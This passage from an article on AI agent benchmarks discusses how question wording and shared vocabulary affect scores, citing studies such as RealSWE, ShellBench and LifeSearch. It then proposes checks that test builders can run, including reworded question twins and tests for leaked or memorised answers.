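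The pattern resembles the one in the skill-library study, where keyword search also declined the most when queries stopped repeating the descriptions' wording. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty as well as wording. People also wouldn't normally type an exam question to find an agent. The outside sets are small, with probably only 48 and 33 scored questions, since the published rates for top results are all multiples of 1/48 for one set and 1/33 for the other.

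### Coding tasks in users' words

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by keeping a task the same and changing only how someone asks for it, as *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) did for coding. It compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's statements. The developers also wrote casually 87% of the time, while 94% of the benchmark's statements were formal.

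Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, leaving the code and the correct fix unchanged. All seven models they tested scored lower, by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4. One model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, moved from fourth place to second. The study didn't include the strongest available models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

They also varied style and information separately for four of the models. When they changed only the style, success on bug fixes didn't change on average, and success on requests for new features fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Leaving out a description of how the software should behave lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points. So the models struggled mainly because users had given them less information.

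*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrites tasks in the style of real users. Kim and colleagues point out that its rewrites change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change causes a drop in scores.

RealSWE's rewrites changed the tone of requests but kept error messages, file paths and code exactly as they were. An agent would use these rare strings to find the right file, so the results don't show that shared wording is unimportant for search agents. A similar experiment for search agents would have to replace the distinctive words.

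### Benchmarks closer to real requests

Several recent benchmarks base their tasks on what people ask agents to do, but developers rarely publish the original requests, partly to protect privacy. *MiroEval* (2026) has 100 research queries, 65 of which follow patterns seen in a private test with users. Its developers rewrote those queries to protect the users.

ShellBench appeared on November 24, 2026. It gives agents short requests for everyday work, along with realistic files such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets, according to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Its developers modeled the 100 tasks on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with agents, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, completed 62.5% of the tasks.

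Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, tested research agents on 203 tasks in Chinese and English. They call the original requests real-user queries, but hired crowd workers wrote them. Experts then added requirements to turn each request into a fuller task. They wrote the criteria for a good report, about 20 per task, only after settling on the task. This order is closer to ordinary searching than BrowseComp's, because nobody had to invent a question for a known answer. The experts may still have learned about a topic while refining the task, and some of that knowledge could have ended up in the wording.

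The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%. This is the average share of the criteria that its reports met, weighted by importance, not the share of reports that were fully correct.

The difference between these scores of about 63% and the 84% that GPT-5.5 reached on BrowseComp can't simply be attributed to inflation, because the tests measure different things. An agent can fail a ShellBench task because it misread a receipt, and a LifeSearch report can lose credit for leaving out a date. Neither benchmark shows how the same agent would do if the same task were worded differently. The scores are good evidence that agents still fail at a lot of ordinary work, but not that backward-built questions are the reason.

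### Checks for test builders

A benchmark's developers can measure the effect of shared wording without building a new benchmark. The easiest way is to run BM25 on each question, much as the developers of the machine-written Wikipedia questions did, and record how high the source document ranks. They can then report an agent's accuracy separately for questions whose source ranks near the top and for the rest.

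Users could then recalculate the score for their own mix of questions, even if they only know the mix roughly. For example, if between 10% and 50% of their questions have high overlap, the uneven agent from the start of this section would score between 45% and 65%. The steady agent would be the better choice anywhere in that range.

Small groups of questions make these scores imprecise. If a fifth of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions had low overlap, a score of 40% on them would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. For a fifth of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions, the margin would be about 12 points. Low-overlap questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing more steps. Having people attempt both groups would help, as it did for LiveBrowseComp. If people do about equally well on the two groups and an agent doesn't, the difference is probably specific to the agent.

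Pairing each question with a reworded version avoids much of this problem. The reworded version keeps the same facts and answer but drops the source's distinctive words. Suppose an agent attempts 300 pairs and solves 45 questions only in the original wording and 15 only in the new wording. Its score is 10 points lower on the new wording, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. With two unrelated sets of 300 questions and scores of 60% and 50%, the margin would be about 8 points.

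Writing good twins is difficult. As RealSWE showed, removing information can do more harm than changing the style, and a vaguer question may have a second right answer. Developers can check for this by giving the agent the source document with each version of the question. If the agent answers both equally well with the document but does worse on the twin when it has to search, its difficulty is finding the document. If it also fails on the twin with the document, the twin probably needs rewriting.

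Even a perfect twin is about a fact that someone chose from the source. The most realistic check is to collect questions from people who haven't seen the document, then look for the answers. This takes a lot of work, because many of the questions will have no suitable answer, as with Natural Questions, and somebody has to decide which answers are right. But developers don't need to replace the whole benchmark, because a few hundred such questions would show whether the ranking of agents changes.

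Having a language model write questions without seeing the documents is a cheaper compromise. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the developers of ViDoRe v3, another document benchmark, did this and had people verify the results. The paper argues that the model still determines what kinds of questions the benchmark contains. The model may also use technical terms that a real searcher wouldn't know yet, as Ma and colleagues found with their machine-written queries.

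None of these checks would detect remembered or leaked answers. Developers can test for memory by running each agent without tools, and for leaks by looking through its search logs for pages that reveal the answers and rerunning the affected questions with those pages blocked. The reworded twins need the same checks, because an agent that remembers an answer can give it however the question is worded, which would make the effect of wording look smaller than it is.
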